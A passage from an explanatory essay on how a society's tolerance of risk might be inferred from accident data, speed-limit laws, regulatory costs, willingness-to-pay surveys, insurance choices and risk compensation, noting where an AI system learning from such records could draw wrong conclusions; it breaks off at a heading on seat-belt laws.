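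Both results can hold. Suppose someone gives two activities the same risk rating but thinks one brings ten times the benefit of the other. That person might accept the more useful activity as it is and want the less useful one to be ten times safer. Existing risk would then be unrelated to benefit, while acceptable risk would rise in proportion to it. Starr may have been right that people want risk to match benefit but wrong that society has achieved it. In that case, an AI system trained on accident records would learn current levels of risk and treat them as the levels people find acceptable.

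The psychologists also had participants rate nine features of each risk, such as whether people take it on voluntarily. The ratings reduced to two dimensions, which helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. A single curve relating deaths to benefits leaves such features out, although Starr partly accounted for them by treating voluntary risks separately.

Another reason to doubt that accident records reveal preferences is that, like the death rates used in wage studies, they leave out what people believed about the danger, as Otway and Cohen pointed out. People may also take up an activity for prestige and hardly think about dying. *Note on Starr's analysis*, a private note of Lederberg's, adds that some people value the thrill of danger, and that the answer depends on where an analyst draws the boundaries of an activity. Slow hazards are a particular problem for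 a theory of trial and error. If a chemical causes cancer 30 years after exposure, its death count stays low for decades and looks like evidence of a well-judged balance.

Starr's approach can still be defended. The 76 League members were not a national sample, and like other survey respondents they did not have to pay for the safety they asked for. In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) argues that flaws alone do not justify rejecting a method that weighs risks against benefits in money, because critics must also show that a better one exists. Her argument is strong when a government has to make a decision with the tools available, but weaker when the task is to infer what people want, since an analyst or a machine can report that the evidence does not settle the question.

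### The price of a higher speed limit

Inferring risk tolerance from deliberate public choices doesn't require assuming that society drifted into a good balance between risk and benefit. American speed limits are an unusually clear case, because many states faced the same choice at the same time. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel. When it let states choose 65 mph for rural interstates in 1987, forty did so immediately. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that the change raised average speeds by about 2.5 mph and fatality rates by roughly 35%.

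Their figure of 125,000 hours per life comes from a simple relationship. In Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, two versions of the analysis imply that a 1% rise in deaths went with a saving of 0.099% or 0.113% in travel time. The midpoint is 0.106%. Before the change, drivers on the affected roads had spent 6.122 billion hours travelling, and 5,187 people had died:

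hours saved per death = (6.122 billion ÷ 5,187) × 0.106 ≈ 125,000

At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, the time was worth about $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of roughly a third of that.

Like a single driver's choice to speed, this gives only an upper limit on the value of a statistical life. But that limit is far below the values of around $10 million that economists have inferred from American wages.

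The study also shows why a large archive of behaviour can mislead an AI system. In the raw records, speed and deaths were virtually unrelated, because people slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. A program that learned only from these records would infer that driving faster does not increase deaths. Ashenfelter and Greenstone avoided this problem by using the change in the law, which altered speeds for reasons largely unrelated to weather or road conditions. They compared rural interstates with similar roads whose limits stayed the same, and with roads in states that kept the old limit.

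The state estimates do not show that some states were more tolerant of risk than others. Separate calculations for the 21 adopting states with good data ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, but chance could account for the whole spread. An AI system that took these figures at face value would infer regional differences in risk tolerance that may be only statistical noise.

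Ashenfelter and Greenstone infer the public's preferences from a law by assuming that legislators knew the trade-off and voted as a driver near the middle of public opinion would have wanted. They have some evidence for both assumptions. A widely distributed 1984 report had described the effects of speed limits on travel and deaths, and no state that adopted the higher limit reversed its decision. Nice (1995), in *Revisiting highway speed limits*, reports that sparsely populated states, where people drive further and meet less traffic, were more likely to raise their limits, as we would expect if states weighed costs and benefits sensibly.

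But researchers disagreed about the trade-off. An article in Access Magazine argued that the higher limit reduced highway deaths, because police could spend less time catching speeders on interstates and fast drivers had less reason to use side roads. Greenstone (2002), in *A Reexamination of Resource Allocation Responses to the 65-MPH Speed Limit*, looked for these shifts and found no evidence of them. That result helps us judge the law's effects, but inferring what legislators wanted depends on what they believed in 1987. Anyone who thought the new limit would save lives as well as time would have voted for it at any VSL, so their vote doesn't show how much they valued a life.

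Legislators also had to decide which harms to count. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) examines the higher limits in California, Oregon and Washington, and counts injuries, fuel and pollution as well as road deaths. Pollution and fetal deaths rose near the affected highways. The table gives the highest VSL (in 2006 dollars) at which raising the limit would still have been worthwhile.

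| Costs that the government counts | Highest VSL that justifies the higher limit ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 5.08 |
| Plus other crashes | 3.70 |
| Plus fuel and climate damage | 2.78 |
| Plus infant and fetal health | 1.96 |
| Plus adult health | 0.87 |

The vote is the same in every row of the table, but an observer who assumes that legislators thought only about fatal crashes would infer a ceiling almost six times as high as one who assumes that they considered everything. Van Benthem regards the estimates for adult health as highly uncertain, but the ceiling drops by more than 60% even without them. An individual driver, who gets the time savings and bears only part of the harm, could reasonably drive faster at any VSL up to $6.02 million. Legislators who followed the wishes of such drivers would have approved a speed limit that did society more harm than good.

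### Five hundred ways to save a life

Speed limits involve one kind of decision, repeated in many places. Testing whether governments trade money for life at a consistent rate requires comparing different kinds of decision. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 American measures and put them on a common scale, the net cost per year of life saved.

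| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Individual measures ranged from saving more money than they cost to costing over $10 billion per extra year of life. The median cost of an extra year of life was about 147 times higher for controlling toxic substances than for medicine.

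The list alone does not show that the United States had no stable risk tolerance. According to its abstract, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* covers any strategy that reduces the chance of premature death and that someone had analysed, which could include proposals that nobody adopted. A consistent country might carry out every measure that costs less than $50,000 per year of life saved and reject all the others, and the costs on a list of its options would still run into the billions. Evidence of inconsistency would be that the country carried out expensive measures but not cheap ones.

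Some expensive measures did go ahead. The think tank NCPA gives the example of plants that refine phosphorus, where controlling radioactive emissions cost $2.8 million a year and would save at most one life a decade. That came to $5.4 million per year of life saved.

A society can accept different levels of risk in different fields and still be consistent. Fischhoff describes a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) survey of many institutions' standards, which found no single level of risk that was acceptable everywhere. He considers this reasonable because benefits differ too. If a country paid up to $50,000 per year of life in every field, it would end up with very safe lifts and less safe motorcycles, because some dangers are cheaper to remove than others. Its risks would differ even though its cut-off price was the same, so only variation in that price needs explaining.

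Part of the spread of prices may reflect a real preference. People might be willing to pay more to prevent a death from a chemical in their drinking water than a death from skiing, because they didn't choose the chemical. The psychologists' finding that the features of a risk affect how much of it people will accept supports this. But other causes would produce the same spread.

Fischhoff notes that a court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, barred the EPA from considering cost when it set the acceptable level of risk, while a presidential order required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. The US Supreme Court also upheld a policy of reducing workers' exposure to toxic substances to the lowest feasible level. An agency under such a law would issue the same rule whether the public valued a year of life at $50,000 or $5 million, so the rule's cost is not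 evidence of what the public would pay.

*Risk within Reason* observes that excessive spending on safety is likely when the people who bear a risk do not share the cost of reducing it. For example, residents near a factory have good reason to demand an expensive filter if the factory's customers will pay for it, while the owners have good reason to oppose even a cheap one. When both sides lobby, the outcome may depend mostly on which is better organised.

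**Ignorance.** The same article argues that society puts too much weight on unlikely but vivid risks, such as traces of carcinogens, and too little on familiar ones, such as cars and diet. Officials may also get poor guidance from experts. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 24 policy analyses that put a dollar value on saving lives. The single values chosen ranged from $55,000 to $7 million, and 15 of the 24 studies valued a life by the earnings lost to a death, which does not measure anyone's willingness to pay for safety.

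If the spread in prices reflects a dislike of imposed risks, an AI system should learn it. But if the spread comes from a statute or a mistake about the danger, copying it would repeat a historical accident, and people would die as a result. The system can't distinguish these cases from the prices alone.

### Separating what a policy values from what it achieves

A better method would use information about what each decision was expected to achieve. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed one for anti-poverty programmes. When a government favours one group, it may care more about that group, or it may simply expect the group to benefit more. The method separates these by first using machine learning to estimate how much each household gains, and then looking for the values that would explain who received help. In simplified form, each household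 gets a score:

score = weight on this household × (v₁ × gain in outcome 1 + v₂ × gain in outcome 2 + …)

The weight shows how much a given benefit to that household counts in the policy, compared with the same benefit to another. The v terms show how much different outcomes count, such as spending on food and children's schooling. A computer adjusts the weights and v terms until the highest-scoring households are, as far as possible, the ones the policy put first.

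Suppose a government has one crash barrier, which would prevent three deaths in Ashton or one in Barley. If it chooses Ashton, it may value lives in the two towns equally. Only choosing Barley would show a strong preference, since the government would have to value a life there more than three times as much as a life in Ashton. An observer who saw barriers going mostly to places like Ashton, but ignored how many deaths they would prevent, would wrongly infer favouritism.

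Giving a group priority does not necessarily mean valuing its welfare more highly. Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families, gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also gained more from the programme. After accounting for these larger gains, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight found that the policy gave indigenous households' welfare a lower weight than other households'.

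Applied to safety, the same approach could estimate how many minutes or dollars a government trades for a death, but only under demanding assumptions. The analyst's estimates of the benefits have to resemble what officials believed at the time, as the dispute over speed limits and deaths shows. The list of outcomes has to include everything officials cared about, or the estimated weights will also reflect whatever was left out. If a minister sent the barrier to Barley to win an election there, the analyst would infer that the government valued lives in Barley more. Officials must also have had a real choice. If a law required barriers to be built in the order in which towns applied, even a complete record of allocations would provide no evidence about officials' values. Progresa's effects were also easier to measure because it had a randomised trial. Governments rarely assign safety rules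 at random, and deaths are rare enough that estimates for a single town or road would be very imprecise.

### When the EPA stopped pricing health

An EPA decision in January 2026 makes these assumptions matter in practice. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the agency will end its long-standing practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, and will consider only the costs to industry. The agency announced the change in a rule on combustion turbines, which power stations use to generate electricity.

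Suppose a proposed limit would cost industry $100 million a year and prevent 20 deaths, or $5 million per death. With a VSL of $10 million, the benefits would be $200 million and the limit would pass. Under the new practice, the analysis would show a cost of $100 million and no monetary benefit. An AI system that assumed the EPA was still weighing costs against benefits as before would infer from a rejection that the value of preventing a death had fallen below $5 million. If the EPA went on to reject limits with lower and lower costs per death prevented, the system's estimate would approach zero.

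Americans' attitudes are very unlikely to have changed so abruptly. The new practice changed how one agency does its accounts, and the federal government was inconsistent, since the Department of Transportation's guidance still put the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. Accepted risk may well rise if the change leads to dirtier air, as experts quoted in the press fear, but that would not show whether people find the additional risk acceptable.

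Elections are a legitimate way for a country to change its policy on risk, but they are poor evidence of the rate at which voters would trade money for cleaner air, because a vote covers everything from taxes to foreign wars. The fact that voters chose the government that made the decision is therefore only weak evidence that their own tolerance changed. A real change in tolerance should also be visible outside the agency. For instance, home buyers would pay a smaller premium for clean air, and residents would stop pressing their state governments for stricter limits. If there were no such signs, it would be sensible to infer that only the government had changed.

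## Do people answer and choose consistently about risk?

Prices, accident records and laws rarely show what people believed about the danger. A survey partly avoids this problem, because the interviewer can state the size of a risk and then ask what someone would pay to reduce it. Researchers can also change one detail of the question at a time. If people had a fixed rate for trading money against risk, details irrelevant to the trade would not change their answers.

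### Larger and smaller cuts in risk

Suppose someone would pay $500 a year to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and the same $500 to lower it by 5 in 10,000. The implied values of a statistical life are

$500 ÷ (1/10,000) = $5 million

$500 ÷ (5/10,000) = $1 million

Standard theory predicts that people will pay almost five times as much for a reduction in the risk of death that is five times as large. If someone pays the same amount for both reductions, the smaller one implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) five times as high as the larger one does. Economists call this failure to pay enough more for the larger reduction scope insensitivity.

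Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues (2001), in *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, asked 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, about an imaginary product that would make them less likely to die over the next ten years. A computer took them through a lesson on probability and showed their risk as coloured squares on a grid of 1,000. One group first considered a cut equal to 5 in 10,000 a year and offered C$601 a year on average. The other first considered 1 in 10,000 and offered C$368. People thus offered only 1.6 times as much for a cut five times as large, which put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at C$1.2 million based on the larger cut and C$3.7 million based on the smaller. The order of the questions also mattered, as people who had already considered the larger cut offered only C$240 for the smaller one.

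Misunderstood probabilities don't seem to be the main cause, since leaving out the people who failed the comprehension test hardly changed the results. But 31% doubted that the product would work, and 40% expected it to bring other benefits. The two averages fit two explanations equally well. People may have offered a fixed sum of about C$310 for doing something about their health, plus about C$58 for each 1 in 10,000 cut in risk, which gives a VSL of only C$0.6 million. Or they may have believed the promise of the small cut but expected the large one to be only 1.6 times as big as the small one, which gives a VSL of C$3.7 million for both cuts.

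Better explanations of risk can make people's answers more consistent. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, showed separate groups different visual aids or none. Without an aid, people's answers did not vary with the size of the risk reduction. With a linear scale, they varied, but not in proportion. With a logarithmic scale or an array of 25,000 dots, the answers were consistent with proportionality.

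*Determinants of willingness-to-pay for cancer risk avoidance* (2019), from the European Union's chemicals agency, ECHA, describes two Czech surveys that got nearly proportional answers using a different method. The questionnaire gave people the chance of getting cancer and the chance of surviving it, and left out the tiny overall risk of dying of it. Doubling the cut in risk raised what people would pay by about 70% in 2014 and 91% in 2019, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from a full doubling. These results exclude anyone who got the first question of a probability quiz wrong, 31% of people in 2014 and 23% in 2019.

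Excluding people who answer inconsistently can change the estimate. Hammitt, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk in China*, analysed a 2016 survey that offered 1,051 residents of Chengdu two reductions in risk, each priced in proportion to its size. Only 42% put a positive value on safety and gave the same answer, yes or no, to both offers. The value of a statistical life was about $178,000 for the full sample and $581,000 for this consistent group, although the two groups were broadly similar in age, education and health. The consistent answers are easier to interpret, but they come from a minority. Training an AI system on them alone would mean assuming that everyone else has the same risk tolerance but expressed it badly.

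### Paying for safety and accepting danger

Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give for a reduction in risk, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to put up with an increase. For small changes, standard theory predicts that the two are nearly equal. In practice, people ask on average for about three times as much as they would pay across all kinds of goods, and about five times as much for health and safety. *Valuing healthcare goods and services* (2020), a newer review, found a smaller ratio of 1.7 for healthcare, though the figure depended heavily on how the analysts treated answers of zero.

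Suppose a household refuses to pay an extra $50 a year for slightly safer tap water, and also refuses a $100 discount for water that is less safe by the same amount. The first refusal implies that the household values that difference in safety at less than $50, but the second implies more than $100, so no single value fits both choices.

Viscusi and Huber (2011), in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, surveyed 4,745 American adults about stomach illness from drinking water to find out why people demand more money to accept a risk than they will pay to reduce it. The usual comparison changes two things at once, because people who pay for safety face a rising cost and a falling risk, while people who accept danger face the opposite. They therefore used all four combinations of rising or falling water bills and rising or falling risk. Most of the gap came from the bills, since people gave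 less weight to a dollar saved than to a dollar spent. A rise in risk had a pronounced extra effect only when bills were falling. The difference in income between paying and receiving money explained less than a penny of the gap.

The same person's attitude to risk can also appear to differ between tasks. In Chapman, Dean and colleagues' *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, a representative sample of 3,000 Americans bought and sold lotteries with real money at stake. Someone who likes risk should value a lottery highly both as a buyer and as a seller. However, the correlation between buying and selling prices was slightly negative in the sample overall, and about 0.15–0.2 in published experiments on students. Each price was relatively stable over time and closely related to other measures of risk aversion, but the two were related to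 different measures. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch, and more data would make each price more precise without reconciling the two.

The gap between paying and accepting might also explain why wage studies give higher VSLs than studies of purchases, since workers accept danger for money and shoppers pay for safety. But Viscusi (2015), in *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment*, found no evidence of significant effects of this kind in labour market estimates. Perhaps people who regularly compare jobs don't treat a change in risk or pay as a loss the way survey respondents do.

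### Imaginary money

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. The most direct test offers similar people the same product, but asks some to imagine buying it and requires others to pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, which combines 77 such studies, found that stated amounts were about 21% higher on average. The gap was larger for expensive and specialised products. For healthcare, Kanya (2019) described the earlier evidence as inconclusive.

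Nobody knows how much to correct the values people state for a risk of death. If everyone exaggerated by 21%, an analyst could divide a stated VSL of $6 million by 1.21 and get about $5 million. But according to the Czech study, there was no known experiment in which people had bought or sold such risks for cash. The exaggeration might well be larger than for ordinary goods, because a cut in the risk of death is both valuable and unfamiliar.

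Hypothetical bias doesn't appear to explain the gap between the amounts people are willing to pay and the amounts they are willing to accept. Viscusi and Huber cite a review that found no significant difference in the ratio of the two amounts between experiments with real stakes and those with imaginary ones.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Real money does not remove every contradiction either. In a type of experiment that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic introduced in 1971, people choose between two bets and separately put a price on each. A typical pair looks like this:

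| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers caused the reversals, but the reversals persisted when they repeated the experiment with real payouts in 1979.

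The opposite pattern, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was much rarer. If chance errors were the cause, both patterns would be common. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of winning it. A program would then infer that people prefer the safer bet if it learned from their choices, but the riskier one if it learned from their prices.

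### Cancer and other dreaded deaths

Some apparent inconsistencies may reflect real preferences. People might pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid dying in a car crash because cancer often involves months of illness and fear. *All cancers are not created equal* cites three studies that found such a premium. In one, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) surveyed a representative American sample and put the premium at 21% over the median VSL for sudden deaths.

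In the Czech surveys, people rated their dread of cancer from 1 to 5, and those who dreaded it most had a higher VSL. In 2019 the VSL was about €4.1 million when the cancer caused no impairment, but €3.0 million when it would keep the patient in bed half the time. The study's model predicts the opposite, that people will pay more to avoid dying of a cancer that causes more suffering. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the offers improved the chance of surviving cancer, and people may value survival less if they expect to be bedridden.

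These questions kept the severity of the illness the same whether or not the person paid. When the researchers redesigned the survey so that paying could also make the illness milder, severity mattered much more. The VSL was €6.5 million when they considered only money and the risk of death, but €2.6 million when they also accounted for the patient's quality of life. ECHA treats this result as preliminary because the option that cost money always combined lower risk with better quality of life. An AI system could learn separate rates for different causes of death, but it would need data in which the risk of death and quality of life vary independently.

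### The same questions years later

If preferences last, the same survey should give similar results a few years later unless people's circumstances have changed. The two Czech surveys gave the same questionnaire to different people, and the VSL rose by 41%, from about €3.0 million in 2014 to €4.2 million in 2019. *On the validity of the estimates of the VSL from contingent valuation* (Alberini and Ščasný, 2021) concludes that income and dread of cancer completely explain the difference.

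Income explains most of the increase in VSL, but largely because the two samples differed. Average household income was 57% higher in the 2019 sample than in the 2014 sample, while Czech incomes had grown by only about 19%. Across both surveys, each 1% increase in income went with a VSL about 0.64% higher. At that rate, the income gap between the samples would raise the VSL by about 33%, whereas national income growth alone would have raised it by about 12%. Dread can't account for the rest of the increase, because the share of people who gave cancer the highest dread rating fell from 44% in 2014 to 35% in 2019, which should have lowered the VSL.

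The 25-fold rise in China is harder to explain. In surveys in Chengdu, the VSL among people who put a positive value on safety rose from $21,500 in 2005 to $550,000 in 2016, while their median income rose less than fourfold. Hammitt and colleagues estimate that income growth could explain this only if the income elasticity were 2.5, but within each survey, people with higher incomes did not offer significantly more for safety.

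The prices in the questionnaire had also changed. Interviewers opened by naming a price and asking whether the person would pay it, and these opening prices rose from 5 to 100 yuan in 2005 to between 300 and 5,000 yuan in 2016. The lowest opening price in 2016 implied a VSL of about $143,000, three times the highest VSL implied by any opening price in 2005. Researchers needed higher prices to measure higher values, but people who are unsure what safety is worth may treat the price as a hint. Some of the 25-fold increase could therefore come from the questionnaire. Asking part of the 2016 sample about the old prices would have tested this.

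Surveys with similar results can also share the same error. Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues (2001), in *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, found very similar values of a statistical life in the Ontario survey and a nationwide American one, but the values ranged from $930,000 to $4.8 million. Surveys can agree well with each other even when the answers within them don't imply a single rate of exchange between money and risk.

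### The same person in different settings

Insurance records let researchers test whether people choose consistently when real money is at risk. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays. Suppose a household pays $30 a year to lower its deductible from $500 to $250 and has a 10% chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saves it $25 a year on average, so paying $30 suggests risk aversion. If the household chooses consistently, its car and home policies should imply similar levels of risk aversion.

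Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested this in 2011 with households that held both kinds of policy, using claims data to estimate how likely each household was to make a claim. They rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences because many households appeared more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. The result assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim. If the household in the example thought it had a 12% chance of a claim, the lower deductible would be worth $30 on average and the choice would show no risk aversion. Later work by Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and others found that people choose deductibles as if small chances of a claim were considerably larger than they are.

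Liran Einav and colleagues (2012) reached a more favourable conclusion using a less demanding test. They studied employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who made five choices about health, drug, dental and disability insurance and one about how to invest their pension savings. The researchers mainly checked whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one choice also did so in the others, without requiring the same level of risk aversion in each. People generally did so across the insurance choices, but the link with pension investments was much weaker. At most about 30% of employees made choices that could be consistent across all six.

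These results are compatible. Ana may buy more insurance than Ben for everything she owns, even though both are more cautious about their houses than their cars. An AI system that had seen them insure their cars could predict who would buy more home insurance, but might be wrong about how much either would pay.

Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of attitudes to risk, including questionnaires about willingness to take risks, reports of how often people did risky things, and behavioural tasks with real payouts. In one task, people earn money by inflating a virtual balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. The behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with one another. The questionnaires agreed better with one another and were also related to reported activities such as smoking. A general tendency to take risks emerged mainly from these self-reports, and it was stable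 among 109 people who took the tests again six months later.

This casts doubt on the idea that behaviour is always better evidence than words. How someone plays a virtual balloon game for a few minutes may depend on how they understand it or feel that day, while a person answering a questionnaire can draw on years of experience. But self-reports may agree with each other partly because people like to describe themselves consistently, and the reports of smoking came from the same people. More importantly, a questionnaire can show that Ana is more cautious than Ben without showing how many dollars or minutes either would trade for a given risk.

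### Small bets and large ones

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a simple theory of risk aversion can't explain people's choices about both small and large gambles. The theory holds that people dislike gambles because an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. Suppose Dana would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. On this theory, the $110 gain must add less utility than the $100 loss takes away. An extra dollar is therefore worth at most 10/11 (100/110) as much to Dana after winning as it is after losing, when Dana has $210 less.

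The same holds for every further step of $210. If Dana became $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth at most 39% of what it is worth now, and after $21,000 it would be worth almost nothing. Adding up the steps puts a ceiling on the value of any prize, measured in dollars at their present worth to her:

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = $2,310

Losses work the other way, since each step down makes a dollar at least 1.1 times as valuable. The eight steps in a loss of $1,680 would cost her at least

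210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ $2,400

Dana should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. By Rabin's more exact calculation, she should refuse even if the possible loss is only $1,000. Many people would turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone with some savings would turn down the large one.

A popular explanation is that people judge a small bet on its own, rather than as part of their total wealth, and dislike losing $100 more than they like winning $110. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) reports an experiment in which people's attitudes to risk changed with the amount of money at stake, even when the chance of winning stayed the same, and attributes this to imprecise mental processing. In either case, an AI system that learned risk aversion from insurance deductibles and applied it to people's life savings would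 predict absurd caution. A VSL does not depend on this theory, but scope insensitivity creates a similar problem when an analyst moves from one size of risk to another.

### Constructed preferences or poor measurement

Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded from preference reversals and similar results that people often construct a preference when asked for one. A person who has never thought about what a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth has to base a figure on something like a suggested price, the previous question or a general feeling about cancer. Fischhoff took an intermediate position in his 1991 essay *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, arguing that people may have definite values for familiar questions but have to work out answers to unfamiliar ones from basic values, such as wanting to protect their children.

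Plott proposed instead that people have consistent preferences but need practice and real incentives to discover them. The gap between what people will pay and what they will accept is smaller for ordinary goods and for things they have experience of valuing in real markets, which supports this view. The survey designs that brought answers closer to proportionality also suggest that some inconsistency comes from poor communication. People can learn from experience what a holiday is worth to them, but they get little useful practice with risks of death. A driver who speeds for 40 years without a crash learns almost nothing about whether a 1 in 10,000 risk was worth the time it saved.

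People seem to have lasting general attitudes to risk, since both the employees in Einav's study and the volunteers in Frey's showed some consistency in how their attitudes compared with other people's. But the exact price they put on a small risk of death seems much more likely to depend on the question they are asked.

More data would remove some of the inconsistencies. If two tests measured exactly the same trait but half the variation in each was due to chance, their scores would correlate at only 0.5. Averaging four attempts at each test would raise the correlation to 0.8. Records of people's beliefs about the danger would also help, as they would in wage studies, and surveys of comparable samples would better measure change over time.

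Preference reversals and the gap between paying and accepting are different because they follow a pattern that averaging would not remove. Residents near an airport might each pay $100 a year to remove a small risk from the flights overhead, but demand $300 to accept the same risk from a new runway. A larger survey could measure both figures more precisely, but it would not produce a single price for the risk. An AI system asked to judge the runway would have to decide whether residents were already entitled to the safety they would lose.

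## What does it mean when people take more risk as things get safer?

People sometimes take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous, which researchers call risk compensation. An observer may mistake this response for a greater tolerance of risk. For example, someone who buys a car with better brakes and starts driving faster may care about saving time and avoiding death exactly as much as before, but be responding to the fact that driving fast is now less dangerous.

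### Peltzman's offset and Wilde's thermostat

The first US car safety regulations, in 1966, required seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In Chicago Booth's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the economist recalls looking for this benefit in the death statistics. He asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, using trends in published death figures and economic and other factors that might affect how people drive. Comparing the estimate with the actual death rate showed no benefit.

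Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers trade safety against driving intensity, which includes speeding, following other cars closely and taking chances at junctions. A safer car makes intense driving less dangerous, so people do more of it. Peltzman reported that this extra risk-taking offset virtually all of the safety gain from regulation. The rules seemed to have saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

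This theory does not require a complete offset, since drivers could take the benefit of a safer car as extra safety, extra speed or some of each. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), where he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk it is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this level to a thermostat setting. Opening a window cools the house for a while, but the heating soon makes up the difference, and only a new setting has a lasting effect. In Wilde's theory, drivers similarly compare the danger they perceive with the danger they will accept, and adjust their driving until the two match.

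Wilde's theory allows for temporary changes while people learn how dangerous things are. When Sweden and Iceland switched to driving on the right, serious accidents fell sharply. Accidents returned to their earlier trend once drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared.

If Wilde were right, a machine could infer a society's risk tolerance from its accident rate, much as one could infer a thermostat's setting from the temperature. Peltzman's theory does not allow this inference. But Wilde's theory is hard to test, because the target level of risk can change. The ILO Encyclopaedia, for example, sets aside periods of high unemployment because it says people then accept less risk. Unless someone measures the target separately, almost any lasting change in accidents could count as a change in the target.

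### The same driver in a safer car

A small model shows how someone can take more risk without any change in what they want. Suppose that a driver's chance of a fatal crash per mile is kv⁴, where v is speed and k is how dangerous the car is. The fourth power matches the WHO's rule that 1% more speed brings 4% more risk of a fatal crash. An hour is worth c to the driver, so each mile costs c/v in time. If L is the loss from a fatal crash, the driver wants to minimise

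cost per mile = c/v + kLv⁴

The cost is lowest where a small change in speed makes no difference to it:

−c/v² + 4kLv³ = 0

v = (c ÷ 4kL)^(1/5)

Putting this speed back into kv⁴ gives the risk that the driver chooses:

risk per mile = k^(1/5) × (c ÷ 4L)^(4/5)

If a new car halves k, the driver's speed rises by about 15%, say from 60 to 69 mph. The risk per mile falls by only about 13%, whereas it would have fallen by 50% at the original speed. Faster driving has offset about three quarters of the potential reduction in risk, but c and L, which are all that the driver cares about, have stayed the same.

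The result depends on what the driver gets from speed. Suppose that each 1% increase in speed is equally welcome, however fast the car is already going. The driver then maximises a × ln(v) − kLv⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the driver likes speed. The best speed satisfies

a/v = 4kLv³, so kv⁴ = a ÷ 4L

The risk per mile no longer depends on how dangerous the car is, so the offset is complete. If a driver values every extra mile per hour equally, as someone who enjoys the sensation of speed might, a safer car leads to more deaths per mile. The table shows the effect of halving k in each case.

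| What the driver gets from speed | Speed | Risk per mile | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved time | +15% | −13% | No change |
| Equal benefit from each 1% | +19% | No change | +19% |
| Equal benefit from each mph | +26% | +26% | +59% |

Wilde's theory predicts that drivers keep their accident risk per hour on the road constant because they have a target level of risk. The top row implies that a driver who only wants to save time would also keep this risk constant, without having any target. A constant accident rate per hour is therefore poor evidence that drivers have a target level of risk.

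Drivers with the same accident rate can also have different risk tolerances. Suppose that Ana and Ben both speed only to save time, and that Ben's car is half as dangerous as Ana's. If they face the same risk per mile, Ben must value an hour about 19% more, relative to his life, than Ana does. So an observed accident rate depends on the danger of the car and the reasons for driving fast, as well as on the driver's risk tolerance.

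Pedestrian deaths offer a way to test for risk compensation. Suppose a seat belt halves the driver's own loss L and does nothing for anyone outside the car. The driver again speeds up by 15%, and if the risk to pedestrians also rises with the fourth power of speed, it goes up by 74%. Real drivers care about hitting people, which would reduce the effect, but if belts make people drive more dangerously, deaths outside cars should still rise.

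### What happened when states required seat belts

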